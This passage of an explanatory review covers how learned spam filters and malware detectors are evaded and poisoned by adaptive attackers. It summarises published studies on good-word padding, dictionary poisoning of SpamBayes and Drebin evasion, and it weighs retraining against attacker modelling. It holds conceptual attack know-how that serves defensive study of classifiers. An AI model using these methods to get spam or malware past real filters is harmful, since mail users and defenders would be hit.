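# How spam filters and malware classifiers have fared against attackers who adapt

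## How learned spam and malware detectors work, and how attackers respond

A spam filter identifies unwanted emails, and a malware detector identifies malicious software, such as viruses, worms, ransomware and spyware. Both first relied on signatures, which are fixed patterns that analysts extracted from known spam or malicious files. A signature catches little besides the attack it was written for, so attackers evaded signatures by slightly varying old attacks. There were also too many malicious files for analysts to write all the signatures by hand. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites counts by the security company Kaspersky of about 21.6 million unique malicious files in 2018 and 33.4 million in 2020.

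Since the early 2000s, defenders have therefore also used learned detectors, programs that label a message or file as harmful or harmless by rules fitted to labelled examples. The examples are already marked as spam or legitimate, or as malicious or benign, and a fitting procedure looks for the rule that separates the two groups with the fewest errors. Defenders still use signatures as well. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes a division of labour in which signatures quickly remove most known attacks and the learned detector handles the rest.

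Attackers react to a learned detection rule by changing their spam or malware to get past it. Programs that read handwritten digits don't face this problem, because people don't change how they write sevens to have them read as ones. The most common response is to collect the new spam and retrain the detector on it. The main question about these detectors is whether retraining is enough, or whether defenders also need to work out what attackers want and how they will react.

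### From a file to a verdict

A learned detector first measures properties of an item, called features, such as whether an email contains a certain word or a program imports a certain function, and records them as a list of numbers. The fitted rule turns the list into a score, which the detector compares with a threshold.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) uses SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, as its test case. SpamBayes splits emails into tokens (roughly, words) and uses past mail to estimate how likely an email containing each token is to be spam. To judge a new email, it combines these estimates using a standard statistical method for combining separate tests. It treats the tokens as independent, even though words such as "cheap" and "watches" tend to appear together. It then compares the combined score with two thresholds to classify the email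 as spam, legitimate or unsure.

For files, Li and colleagues give the example of Drebin, a detector for Android apps. It reads yes-or-no features from the app's package without running the app, such as whether the app asks for permission to send text messages, whether its code calls a function that returns the phone's identity number, and whether it contains a particular web address. Drebin records each feature as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. Training gives every feature a weight, and the detector labels an app malicious if the weights of the features present add up to a high enough total. Other detectors work without a hand-picked list of features. For example, MalConv, a neural network for Windows programs, takes in the raw bytes of a file and forms its own features during training.

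Suppose a spam filter gives every email a score between 0 and 1 and blocks those that score above a threshold. In a test on 100 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones, a threshold of 0.5 might block 95 of the spam messages and 4 of the legitimate ones. Raising the threshold to 0.9 might let those 4 legitimate emails through, but also 15 of the blocked spam messages. As long as the scores stay the same, moving the threshold only trades false positives (harmless items blocked) against false negatives (harmful items let through). Reducing both kinds of error requires better scores. The two kinds are also rarely equally serious. Barreno and colleagues regard a spam filter that misfiles 10% of legitimate mail as unusable, however much spam it stops.

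This approach depends on the items a detector classifies in use coming from the same distribution as its training set, an assumption statisticians call stationarity. If the distributions differ, low error in training doesn't guarantee low error next month.

### Evasion, poisoning and drift

Evasion means changing a harmful item so that an already trained detector classifies it as harmless, without changing the detector itself. Biggio and colleagues give the example of a spammer who learns that a filter reacts to the word "cheap" and writes "che4p" instead.

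Poisoning means feeding a detector misleading training examples or labels so that it learns the wrong rule. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer whose sales pitch begins "What watch do you want?" Before the campaign, the spammer sends harmless mail with the same words in a different order. A filter that only records which words occur cannot tell the two texts apart. If its owner retrains it on the harmless mail as legitimate, it learns to associate those words with legitimate mail and later lets the pitch through. The attack requires the retraining to happen before the campaign, and it works less well for words that already point strongly to spam.

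Drift is change over time in the items a detector classifies, whether or not anyone intended to evade it. For example, if a new version of Android adds functions and honest developers start using them, this year's apps will no longer resemble the ones the detector was trained on. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on keeping malware detectors current, lists new platform features, programming interfaces and programming habits among the causes of drift, along with changes in the malware itself.

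Drift and evasion are hard to separate in practice. Lakhotia (2012) points out that malware evolves to defeat detection, so much of what looks like drift in a malware collection is probably the combined effect of many separate acts of evasion. Whatever the cause, He, Lei and colleagues (2024) say that rapid change, especially the arrival of new malware families, can push a classifier's accuracy down to near-random levels. A falling detection rate is not enough to tell whether drift or evasion is responsible. The distinction matters because a malware author, unlike a new Android function, may respond to the next version of the detector. Poisoning complicates the response to drift, because retraining, the usual remedy, is also how poisoned examples get in.

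### Sorting the attacks

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks by three independent properties. The first is influence, which is "causative" if the attacker has some control over the training data and "exploratory" if the attacker only exploits the detector's existing mistakes. The second is the type of failure the attacker wants, either missed attacks (a violation of "integrity") or false alarms that get in the way of normal use (a violation of "availability"). The third is specificity, which is "targeted" if the attacker cares about one particular item or victim and "indiscriminate" if the attacker cares about a broad class of them. Barreno and colleagues give a spam example for each of the four combinations of influence and failure type.

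| | Harmful items get through | Harmless items go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker influences training | Innocent-looking mail teaches the filter to accept a coming spam campaign | Spam padded with ordinary words teaches the filter to block ordinary mail |
| Attacker leaves training alone | A spammer rewords or disguises spam until the filter passes it | A spammer forges the victim's address as the sender, and bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail |

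Each of the four kinds of attack has a targeted and an indiscriminate version, which makes eight classes. A spammer may want to block ordinary mail because a user who loses enough real email will probably switch the filter off, which lets the advertisements through. A business might also want to block a competitor's orders. Barreno and colleagues successfully carried out this kind of attack on SpamBayes. They found few attacks of the forged-sender kind aimed at the learning part of a system, and suspect this is because attackers who can't influence training have easier ways to cause disruption.

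The classification also specifies the order in which the attacker and defender act. In an exploratory attack, the defender chooses a learning method and trains the detector, and the attacker then decides what to send, perhaps after probing the detector. In a causative attack, the attacker also acts before training. Running a mail service is much like repeating either exchange week after week.

Later authors have kept most of this scheme. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) match causative attacks to poisoning and exploratory attacks to evasion, and they add attacks on privacy, which are attempts to extract information about the system, its users or its data. The American standards body NIST (2025) uses availability, integrity and privacy as the main headings of its classification, and distinguishes poisoning, which happens during training, from evasion, which happens once the detector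 is in use. In research on malware detection, Li and colleagues found far more work on evasion than on poisoning, and far more on indiscriminate attacks than on targeted ones.

### What attackers know, and what they can change

An attacker might know up to four things about a detector: its training data, its features, its learning method and the weights that training produced. A white-box attacker knows all four, while a black-box attacker sees at most the detector's verdicts or, sometimes, its scores. In many cases between these extremes, the attacker knows the features and the general method, collects similar data, trains a stand-in detector and practises on it, hoping that whatever fools the stand-in also fools the original. Li and colleagues conclude that knowing the defender's features is critical to this approach.

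Biggio and Roli are sceptical of claims that an attacker can succeed with no knowledge at all. Anyone attacking a malware detector knows what it is for, and so roughly what its training data look like. The attacker also needs some idea of the kind of features it uses. For example, adding code that never runs may change the verdict of a detector that reads files, but it has no effect on one that watches programs as they run. White-box tests, which assume the attacker knows everything about the detector, measure the worst case, which is useful to a defender even if hardly any real spammer knows that much.

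Attackers also face limits on what they can change. Spammers who garble a message too much to disguise it sell less. Malware authors have even less freedom. Android requires an app to declare the permissions it uses, so an attacker who deletes a suspicious permission from the declaration gets an app that fails when it runs. Researchers therefore distinguish feature-space attacks, which alter only the list of feature values, from problem-space attacks, which alter a real file or message that must still work. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) recounts that research on malware evasion began in the feature space. The altered feature values in such an attack may not correspond to any usable file.

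Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, put this gap into mathematics. Write *z* for a file and φ(*z*) = *x* for its list of feature values. A feature-space attack finds a change δ such that the detector calls *x* + δ harmless. A real attacker needs a new file *z*′ whose feature list comes close to *x* + δ, and there is generally no recipe for working back from a list to a file. The new file also has to satisfy four constraints:

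- the attacker must have the means to make the change (adding code is often possible where removing it is not);
- the file must keep its function, which in practice means passing a set of tests, since no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing;
- it must look plausible to a person who inspects it;
- it must survive routine clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs, before the detector sees it.

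Meeting these constraints requires further changes. Added code needs valid inputs and its own supporting components, and those show up as features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η, so the file's feature vector becomes *x* + δ + η. The attacker usually cannot calculate η in advance, and it may raise or lower the score.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a problem-space attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists within the permitted changes, and that the reverse does not hold. If the defender has described the permitted changes correctly, a detector that withstands every feature-space attack is therefore also safe from real files. A detector that fails the feature-space test may or may not be vulnerable to real files. Drebin was vulnerable in practice. Working with about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, and assuming a white-box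 attacker, they automatically produced altered malicious apps that evaded both Drebin and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average.

### Four responses, and who does the thinking

Narrow retraining requires the fewest assumptions about attackers. The defender refits the same kind of detector to newly labelled examples, without modelling who made them or why, and relies on next week's attacks resembling this week's. After enough messages containing "che4p" are labelled as spam, the filter learns to treat the word as a sign of spam. Biggio and colleagues describe the result as a perpetual, reactive arms race in which the defender is always responding to the previous attack. Labelling the new examples also takes work, and for malware it takes experts' time.

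A defender can instead use adversarial training, which means simulating evasions and adding them to the training set. To do this, the defender has to judge which changes attackers can make. According to Li and colleagues, the success of adversarial training depends on whether the defender can find the most powerful attack, and they saw no theoretical reason to expect that protection against the simulated attacks would extend to different ones.

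Defenders who change a detector's features or inputs must judge what attackers cannot easily alter. Barreno and colleagues cite a spam filter that matches fragments of words inexactly, so that a misspelt word still counts as similar to the original. The ideal is a conserved feature, one that an attacker cannot remove without breaking the harmful function. When spammers began to put their text inside pictures in the mid-2000s, filter designers added software that reads text from images. Spammers responded by adding visual noise, and researchers turned to features of the images themselves.

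Defences that act on attackers' aims and costs require the strongest assumptions. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues proposed a filter that assumes each change to a message has a known cost to the spammer. In effect, it checks whether each email could be spam disguised at the lowest possible cost. Barreno and colleagues observe that this assumes the spammer responds optimally to the original, unadjusted filter. If spammers change nothing, the adjusted filter misclassifies some messages that the original would have classified correctly. Mail services also use cruder measures that need no mathematical model, such as suppressing bounce messages and blocking remote images so that spammers learn less about which messages arrived.

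Adversarial training, feature changes and cost-based defences all involve some attacker modelling, which means designing a defence from an explicit account of attackers' aims, costs or likely reactions. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) argues that anticipating attacks before a detector is deployed delays each round of the arms race, because attackers need more time, skill and money to evade it. Biggio and colleagues concede that no such model covers unknown or changing aspects of the adversary.

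Defences also differ in where the modelling of the attacker happens. Dalvi's filter contains a model of the spammer and uses it on every message. In adversarial training, the model is part of the training procedure, and the finished detector is an ordinary set of weights with no representation of the attacker. With image spam, the designers did the modelling and adapted the filter themselves, by noticing what spammers were doing and deciding what the filter should measure next.

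Some human work improves a detector without modelling the attacker, however. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, 2015) describes a system that chooses files for human reviewers to label at each retraining. Its selection method raised detection by 17 percentage points over a standard method of sending reviewers the files the detector is least certain about. Reviewers can label a file as malicious without considering who wrote it or what the attacker will try next, so the gain should be credited to narrow retraining with better labels.

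### What would count as evidence

Narrow retraining, which gives a detector fresh labelled examples and nothing else, was enough if it kept missed attacks and false alarms tolerable for years while attackers were seriously trying to evade the detector, and if the owner could afford the labels. A test of this has to train the detector on past data and measure its errors on later data. The evidence would be stronger if a second detector, built on a model of attackers and run alongside the first, did no better.

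Several findings would count against retraining. Errors might climb between retrainings faster than labels arrive. Attackers might evade each retrained detector with the same trick and no extra effort, or use retraining to plant poisoned examples. Retraining might also catch more attacks only by raising more false alarms. *Exposing the Limitations of Machine Learning for Malware Detection* reports something close to that last result. Retraining improved detection of malicious samples only marginally and made performance on benign ones worse. But the paper proposes a different way of retraining as the remedy, so its finding counts more against common practice than against retraining in general.

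A fall in attacks does not prove that a defence worked. Image spam declined after 2007, but Biggio and colleagues call the cause debatable, since images also required more time and bandwidth from spammers than text. Similarly, evading a detector once in a laboratory does not show that retraining fails. Pierazzi and colleagues evaded Drebin, which they chose partly because earlier research had found it among the best Android detectors when it was retrained often. The two findings are compatible, because the earlier research tested frequent retraining against malware in circulation, while the later attack targeted a fixed copy of Drebin whose weights the attacker knew. Testing whether retraining would have caught up would require adding the evasive apps to the training set, refitting the detector and letting the attacker try again.

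## Updating a spam filter as spammers change their messages

Spam filters that count words were an early test of narrow retraining, because a user can supply a new labelled example by pressing a button. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) described one that he had helped to build for a web-based mail reader. He had first spent about six months writing rules by hand. A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam he had collected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his normal mail. But the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more normal mail. Graham also disliked writing rules because it meant thinking like a spammer, which counting words did not require.

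### A filter that counts words

Graham started with two collections of about 4,000 messages each, one of spam and one of normal mail. His program splits every message, including its headers and web formatting, into tokens and counts how often each token occurs in each collection. If a token occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* normal ones, the program estimates the probability that an email containing it is spam as

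*p* = (*b*/*B*) / (*b*/*B* + 2*g*/*G*)

The 2 is a deliberate bias towards letting mail through, since Graham thought that losing a real email was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. He kept every estimate between 0.01 and 0.99 and gave a value of 0.4 to tokens the program had never seen. For a new email, the program picks the fifteen tokens whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

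*P* = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ / (*p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₁₅))

It treats the email as spam if *P* is above 0.9.

Leaving out the factor of 2, suppose that spam and normal mail are equally common, and that an email contains three words that are each 20 times as likely to appear in spam as in normal mail. If nothing else in the email is informative, the odds that it is spam are 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000 to 1. The spammer then adds nine words that are each 3 times as likely to appear in normal mail as in spam. These divide the odds by 3⁹, or 19,683, so the odds are now about 2.5 to 1 that the email is normal. Seven added words would have been enough to get it past the filter, which only blocks email with a spam probability above 0.9. Researchers call adding such words a good-word attack.

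Retraining can undo the attack quickly. Suppose one of the added words used to appear in 3% of normal mail and 1% of spam. Once 2% of the spam in the training set contains the added words, that word appears in about 3% of both and is no longer evidence either way. When this has happened to all nine words, the odds that the spammer's email is spam return to 8,000 to 1.

After retraining, the nine good words no longer help normal mail get through either. A legitimate email might contain one of the spam words and three of the nine good ones. Before the attack, the odds that it was spam were 20 to 27, a probability of about 43%, and the filter delivered it. After retraining, the odds are 20 to 1, or about 95%, and the filter blocks it. The harm is greater if a fifth of the training spam contains the padding, because each added word then becomes about 7 times more likely to appear in spam than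 in normal mail and counts against any email that contains it.

Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no normal mail. *Better Bayesian Filtering* compares this with a similar filter from 1998 that caught 92% of spam and wrongly blocked 1.16% of normal mail. Graham measured his results on his own mailbox, at a time when spammers had little reason to attack filters like his. One of the few spam messages that got through, an advertisement for a web service, was in effect an unplanned good-word attack, because it happened to be full of words such as "perl", "python" and "scripting", which Graham, who writes about programming languages, saw constantly in his real mail.

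Graham expected the filter to cope with deliberate attacks for two reasons. First, it would learn new disguises, such as "che4p" in the previous section, and a misspelling is stronger evidence of spam than the original word because only spammers write it. Second, each user's filter would be trained on their own mail, so a spammer could not know which words would help. In Graham's case, "Lisp", the name of a programming language, was such strong evidence of legitimate mail that it worked almost like a password. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports a later, similar proposal to treat common words as neutral, because an attacker can guess them, and to trust words that only the individual user is likely to receive. Although Graham wanted to avoid thinking like a spammer, he did consider how spammers might respond when he chose the design. After that, he relied on updated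 word counts to keep the filter current.

### How many words an attacker needs

Lowd and Meek measured the attack in their 2005 paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that volunteers using Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, had labelled as spam or legitimate. One, a naive Bayes filter of the same family as Graham's, estimates each word's weight separately. The other, a maximum entropy filter, adjusts all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail. They tested both on 10,000 messages that other users had received in the first week of May 2004, and set each filter to block 10% of legitimate mail. That rate is far too high for real use, but some of the apparent errors came from users mislabelling their mail.

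One study measured how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the currently blocked spam delivered. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because so many spammers had already done this that the average dictionary word had become a sign of spam. Better-chosen words worked, and sending test messages to the filter to see which ones it let through worked better still.

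| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes: words needed | Maximum entropy: words needed | Test messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common words in English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 | None |
| Words common in English but rare in spam (best list) | 112 | 149 | None |
| The first good words found by testing | 59 | 20 | About 3,100 and 4,300 |
| The best words found by testing | 29 | 9 | About 62,000 and 69,000 |

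On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter. But it was much easier to beat for attackers who could test messages against it, because it gave a few words very large weights. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a setting that held the weights down, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still the weaker filter under attack. Anyone choosing between the two on a normal accuracy test would therefore have picked the one that was easier to attack.

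Whether 60,000 test messages is too many depends on how much spam they would help deliver. Lowd and Meek thought it would be reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million spam messages past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

They then tested retraining by padding each spam message in half of the test set with words from a list of 1,000 good ones until it got through, and adding the result to the training data with extra weight. Before retraining, padding with the first good words found cut the amount of spam that the naive Bayes filter blocked by 63%, and padding with the best words cut it by 87%. The maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less spam in both cases. After retraining, both filters blocked almost exactly as much padded spam as they had unpadded spam, and slightly more in most cases.

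This is the best early result for narrow retraining, and Lowd and Meek called frequent retraining the only remedy they had found effective. But the attacker in the experiment kept drawing words from the same list after the filter had been retrained on it. A real spammer could look for a new list. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed, and hoped, that filters could be retrained faster than spammers could find one. They reported only how much spam was blocked, so the effect on normal mail containing those words is unknown.

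They thought other defences were weaker. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could find real paragraphs rich in good words. They also mentioned briefly, in 2005, that a spammer could use a language model to write sentences around the good words. A filter could give deliberately inconsistent verdicts to confuse anyone testing it, but an attacker could average these out by sending more tests, and the inconsistency would make the filter misclassify some messages.

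Lowd and Meek (2005) asked in a companion study, *Adversarial Learning*, how much an attacker must learn about a filter to get spam past it with few changes. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can test others against the filter. For filters that add up a weight for each word present, they proved that the attacker can always find a disguise needing at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of tests required grows only moderately with the number of words the filter knows. In practice the disguises were closer to the minimum than that. Against the naive Bayes filter, the median successful attack changed 23 words after about 261,000 tests. With only 1,000 common words to choose from, it changed 34 words after about 25,000 tests. The filters stayed fixed throughout, and Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about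 a filter would still help after the filter is retrained.

### Anticipating the spammer's reply

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues suggested that a filter that expects the padding might not have to wait for examples of it. They treated spam filtering as a game and argued that ordinary methods for handling drift would not be enough, because spammers change their mail in response to the filter.

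In their game, the filter starts out as plain naive Bayes. The spammer knows all its weights, and gains 20 points for each spam delivered and pays 1 point for each word added. The spammer therefore makes the cheapest set of changes that gets a message through, and gives up if it costs more than 20. The filter's owner knows all this too, and moves second. Write *A*(*x*) for what the spammer turns an email *x* into. When an email *x*′ arrives, the probability of seeing it as spam is no longer just the probability that somebody wrote it that way. It is the total over every original that would have ended up as *x*′:

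*P*ₐ(*x*′ | spam) = Σ *P*(*x* | spam), summed over all *x* with *A*(*x*) = *x*′

Adding this up over every possible original email would take far too long, but the filter can skip most of them. A spammer who wants to add as few words as possible makes no unnecessary changes, so undoing any one change to a disguised email would make the filter label it spam again. The filter can therefore look for words whose removal would have this effect. In the experiments, this took less than 5 milliseconds per email.

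Dalvi and colleagues tested the filter on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to it. These are the results when blocking a normal message cost ten times as much as missing a spam:

| Spammer's move | Plain filter: spam missed | Plain filter: normal mail blocked | Anticipating filter: spam missed | Anticipating filter: normal mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
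| None | 94 | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| Adds words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Adds words, paying by length | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Swaps words for synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

When spammers added words to their messages, the filter designed to anticipate such changes regained all the performance that the plain filter had lost. It also blocked less legitimate mail, because it was built on the assumption that sensible spammers disguise obvious spam. It therefore rated a message that looked like obvious spam as more likely to be legitimate than the plain filter did.

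These results depend on the assumption that the spammer responds optimally to the unadjusted filter, which Lowd and Meek called unrealistic. Real spammers are sloppier in some ways and better informed in others. Dalvi and colleagues also compared their filter with a plain one that had not been trained on padded messages. A plain filter retrained on padded spam would have performed better, judging by what Lowd and Meek found a year later.

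In one version of the study, the spammer and the filter repeatedly took turns adapting. Each round, the spammer learned a new model of the filter and padded messages with the words that now looked best. Once those words filled the spam, the updated filter stopped treating them as good, so the spammer switched to others. After the old words disappeared from the spam, the filter treated them as good again, and the spammer went back to them. The filter's performance swung between two levels and never settled. The anticipating filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but it did not stop the cycle. A filter retrained only on the latest spam can therefore miss old tricks that are no longer in its training data, so keeping some old spam in the training set may help.

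### Which tricks died out

In laboratory experiments, spammers change tactics whenever it helps them. In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb examined a large public archive of spam to find out whether real spammers did the same. They used SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that runs hundreds of small tests on a message, many of them handwritten, and adds up the scores of those that match. One test looks for misspellings of "Viagra". Each test detects a particular trick, so the share of messages matching it each month shows how common the trick was.

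Pu and Webb sorted 495 tests for spammers' tricks into three groups, according to Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends*. In 236 cases (48%), the trick disappeared or nearly disappeared during the study. In 64 (13%), it persisted even though filters could detect it. The other 195 (39%) rose and fell in ways that fitted neither pattern. Irwin and Friedman later repeated the exercise on their own collection of 169,274 spam messages from 2003 to 2007, and classed 51% as extinct and 31% as persisting. They acknowledge that the two sets of figures are hard to compare, because they used a different version of SpamAssassin and had to invent their own sorting rules. Their rule for extinction also counts tricks that hardly ever appeared in their collection, which probably inflates the extinct total.

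A trick can disappear for reasons unrelated to filters, so it helps to know when filters began to detect it. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) ran six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on about 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. Most tricks became less common after a release that detected them. For example, the use of web formatting to disguise text grew in 2003 and began to decline at the end of that year, and SpamAssassin added tests for it in 2004. Guerra and colleagues take this as confirmation that detection caused the decline. The evidence is weaker than that because the decline began before the release, although other filters may have detected the trick sooner.

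Spammers kept putting illegal characters in the subject line for years after SpamAssassin began to detect them in 2003. The practice dipped at first, then rose, and did not fall for good until after 2008. A single match is rarely enough for SpamAssassin to mark a message as spam, so a spammer can tolerate one if the rest of the message scores low. Some spammers may also have been using old software and not paying attention. In 2010, the newest SpamAssassin release was the best at recognising about 60% of the spam, and older releases were better at recognising the rest.

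Each release best matched the spam from the year before it came out. The January 2007 release was the best match for more than 65% of the spam sent in 2006 and less than 30% of that sent in 2007. Its share rose again in 2010, and Guerra and colleagues suspect spammers had noticed that the newer release no longer detected some old tactics well. If so, this is the same cycle that appeared in the simulated game.

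Keeping SpamAssassin current took more than narrow retraining. The January 2007 release added 367 tests and dropped 231, and people had to decide what many of those tests should look for. Wang, Irani and Pu studied fifteen years of the same archive in *Is Email Business Dying?* and still described spam as a persistent problem at a time when its overall volume was reportedly falling.

### Spam with no words to count

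Refitting word weights only helps if the filter receives the words intact. A parser first turns the raw message into text, which may differ from what the reader sees on screen. Spammers exploited this difference by breaking up telltale words with punctuation or invisible formatting, so the filter counted meaningless fragments of words that people could still read.

Retraining works against words that spammers have split up only if the same fragments recur. Graham's program gives a fragment it hasn't seen before a value of 0.4, which is so close to neutral that the fragment would rarely make the list of fifteen tokens. It is better to fix the parser so that it rejoins the split words. Graham had his program delete hidden comments in the formatting without treating them as breaks between words, so a word split by a comment became whole again before the counting began.

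Image spam hid the sales pitch from word-counting filters by putting it in a picture. Graham had predicted that filters would leave spammers room for little more than a bland sentence and a link, which would sell hardly anything. With a picture, spammers could include a full pitch again. The filter could use only the headers, the formatting and whatever harmless text the spammer put beside the picture. Retraining it on thousands of image spams might lead it to treat certain senders, or any email with a picture, as suspicious, but it still couldn't read the text in the pictures. In its review of spam in 2006, Kaspersky described graphical techniques as the year's distinguishing feature.

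Defenders responded by reading the text in images with optical character recognition. Google did this for Gmail, according to a company statement quoted in *Is Google winning the spam wars?* (2007), a post on a personal blog. Retraining then became useful again, because the filter had words to count, at least until spammers distorted the images. By 2007 such distortion was common enough that *The Spammers' Compendium*, Virus Bulletin's announcement of a talk on five years of spammers' tricks, promised data on how well the software could read deliberately obscured text. Reading images also takes far more computing than counting words, and a large mail service has to do it for many messages.

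In both cases a person had to notice that the filter's input differed from what the reader saw, and then change that input. The filter could not have detected the difference from more labelled examples.

### Gmail's record

*The War Against Spam* (2007), by Google employees Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, described how Gmail combined fixed rules, learned rules, clustering of similar messages and a running score for each sender's reputation. The paper called spam filtering a success story for machine learning and said that the system caught the "overwhelming majority" of spam, but it gave no error rates.

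Spammers usually changed their methods slowly, for instance by moving to free email accounts with good reputations once filters began to check where mail came from. But in a concentrated campaign, such as a phishing attack (an attempt to trick people into giving up passwords or money) on one bank's customers, the source and content could change every hour, so the filter had to adapt from few examples.

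Those examples came largely from users pressing "Report Spam" and "Not Spam", which many users rarely or never did. If fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam report it, and the system treats every unreported message as normal, most copies enter the training set with the wrong label. Retraining would teach the filter to let that spam through. Taylor and colleagues used rules of thumb to choose which unreported messages to trust, along with learning methods that need few labels. Spammers could also add wrong labels by pressing "Not Spam" from their own accounts.

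Google also decided against sorting each user's spam folder from most to least suspicious, although this would have helped people find wrongly blocked mail. Spammers regularly sent themselves test messages, and the order would have shown them how close they were to getting through. Lowd and Meek's attackers had needed thousands of tests when they could see only whether each message was blocked.

On a page explaining Gmail's filtering, Google defined the false positive rate as the share of good mail that users reported as "Not spam". The true rate must be higher, by an unknown amount, because users can't report lost emails they never find, and Taylor and colleagues wrote that a large number of users hardly ever looked in their spam folders.

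In November 2007, Google also told *Wired* that spam attempts had fallen over the past year as a share of the email passing through Gmail. Slashdot's *Are Spammers Giving Up?* (2007) quotes the article, which says Google thought its filters were so good that spammers had stopped trying. Other experts disagreed and pointed out that spam attempts overall were still rising, although the amount reaching most people's inboxes had stayed about the same. This suggests that filters in general were keeping pace. However, the blogger who quoted Google on reading images had seen Gmail's filter fail seriously in July 2007. The problem was under control by August, and three months of excellent results followed.

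Ceschin and colleagues, in a review of machine learning for security, quote a later estimate that 68% of blocked phishing mail differs from one day to the next. A filter that recognised only the previous day's messages would miss most of that mail. The estimate covers only blocked mail, which the filter recognised despite the changes, and doesn't measure how many other messages got through.

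## Keeping poisoned examples out of the training data

A mail service that retrains its filter every week uses messages from strangers and labels from its users. Spammers send many of those messages and can open accounts to add labels too, so they supply part of the training data.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), measured how much harm poisoned examples could do. They imagined an organisation that uses SpamBayes and regularly retrains it on everyone's mail. Their attacker could write anything in the body of a message but could not freely choose the headers, and the organisation always labelled the attack messages as spam. Those labels were correct, so checking them by hand would not have stopped the attack.

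### How 101 messages spoiled SpamBayes

If a token occurs in *b* of *B* spam messages and *g* of *G* normal ones, SpamBayes gives it a raw score of

*p* = *Gb* / (*Gb* + *Bg*)

This is Graham's estimate without the factor of 2. SpamBayes then pulls the scores of rarely seen tokens towards a preset value, with little effect on words it has seen dozens of times.

Suppose the training set holds 5,000 normal and 5,000 spam messages. An attacker sends 101 messages that all contain the same two words, and the owner adds them to the training set as spam.

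| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Common word, in 500 normal messages | In 50 of 5,000 spam messages: score 0.09 | In 151 of 5,101 spam messages: score 0.23 |
| Rare word, in 20 normal messages | In 2 of 5,000 spam messages: score 0.09 | In 103 of 5,101 spam messages: score 0.83 |

Before the attack, both words were equally good evidence of normal mail. Afterward, the common word is still evidence of normal mail, but the rare one has become strong evidence of spam, because the 101 extra messages far outnumber the 22 that contained it before.

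To judge an email, SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens with scores *f* far from 0.5 and combines them by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised. For *n* tokens, it calculates

*H* = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ ln *f*)

where χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom. It calculates *S* in the same way from 1 − *f*, and the email's score is (1 + *H* − *S*)/2. A score up to 0.15 means normal, a score above 0.9 means spam, and anything in between means unsure. An email judged on ten words that each score 0.09 gets a total very close to 0. If the attack moves five of those words to 0.23 and five to 0.83, the total rises to about 0.63, and SpamBayes is unsure. If all ten are rare words that move to 0.83, the total is 0.99, and the email goes to the spam folder.

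The attacker doesn't need to know which words the victim's mail contains. Nelson and colleagues describe what they call a dictionary attack, in which every attack message includes a huge list of words. They tested an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups. The test used 10,000 messages from a public collection of real mail, half of them spam. Adding 101 attack messages containing the Usenet list, or 1% of the total, made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of normal mail. The dictionary did less damage because it lacked the slang and common misspellings found in email. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from a filter in this state.

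The 1% figure makes the attack look smaller than it was, since each message contained about 90,000 words or more. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that 204 attack messages held 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original collection in the Usenet version, and 7 times as many in the dictionary version. At 1%, or 101 messages, the ratio would be a little over 3. A rule against training on enormous emails would have stopped the attack in this form. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could get around such a rule but chose not to pursue the question, so their experiment doesn't show how many ordinary-looking messages it would take to do the same damage.

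Retraining on more clean mail repairs the damage slowly. If the owner doubles the training set with clean mail in the original proportions, the rare word's score falls only from 0.83 to 0.72. To recover faster, the owner has to find and remove the attack messages or discard old mail.

### Blocking one particular email

Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused attack, meant to keep the victim from receiving one particular legitimate email. Their example is a contractor who wants a customer to miss a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words that the bid will probably include, such as the names of the competitor's products and employees. After the customer's filter retrains on this spam, the real bid looks like spam to it.

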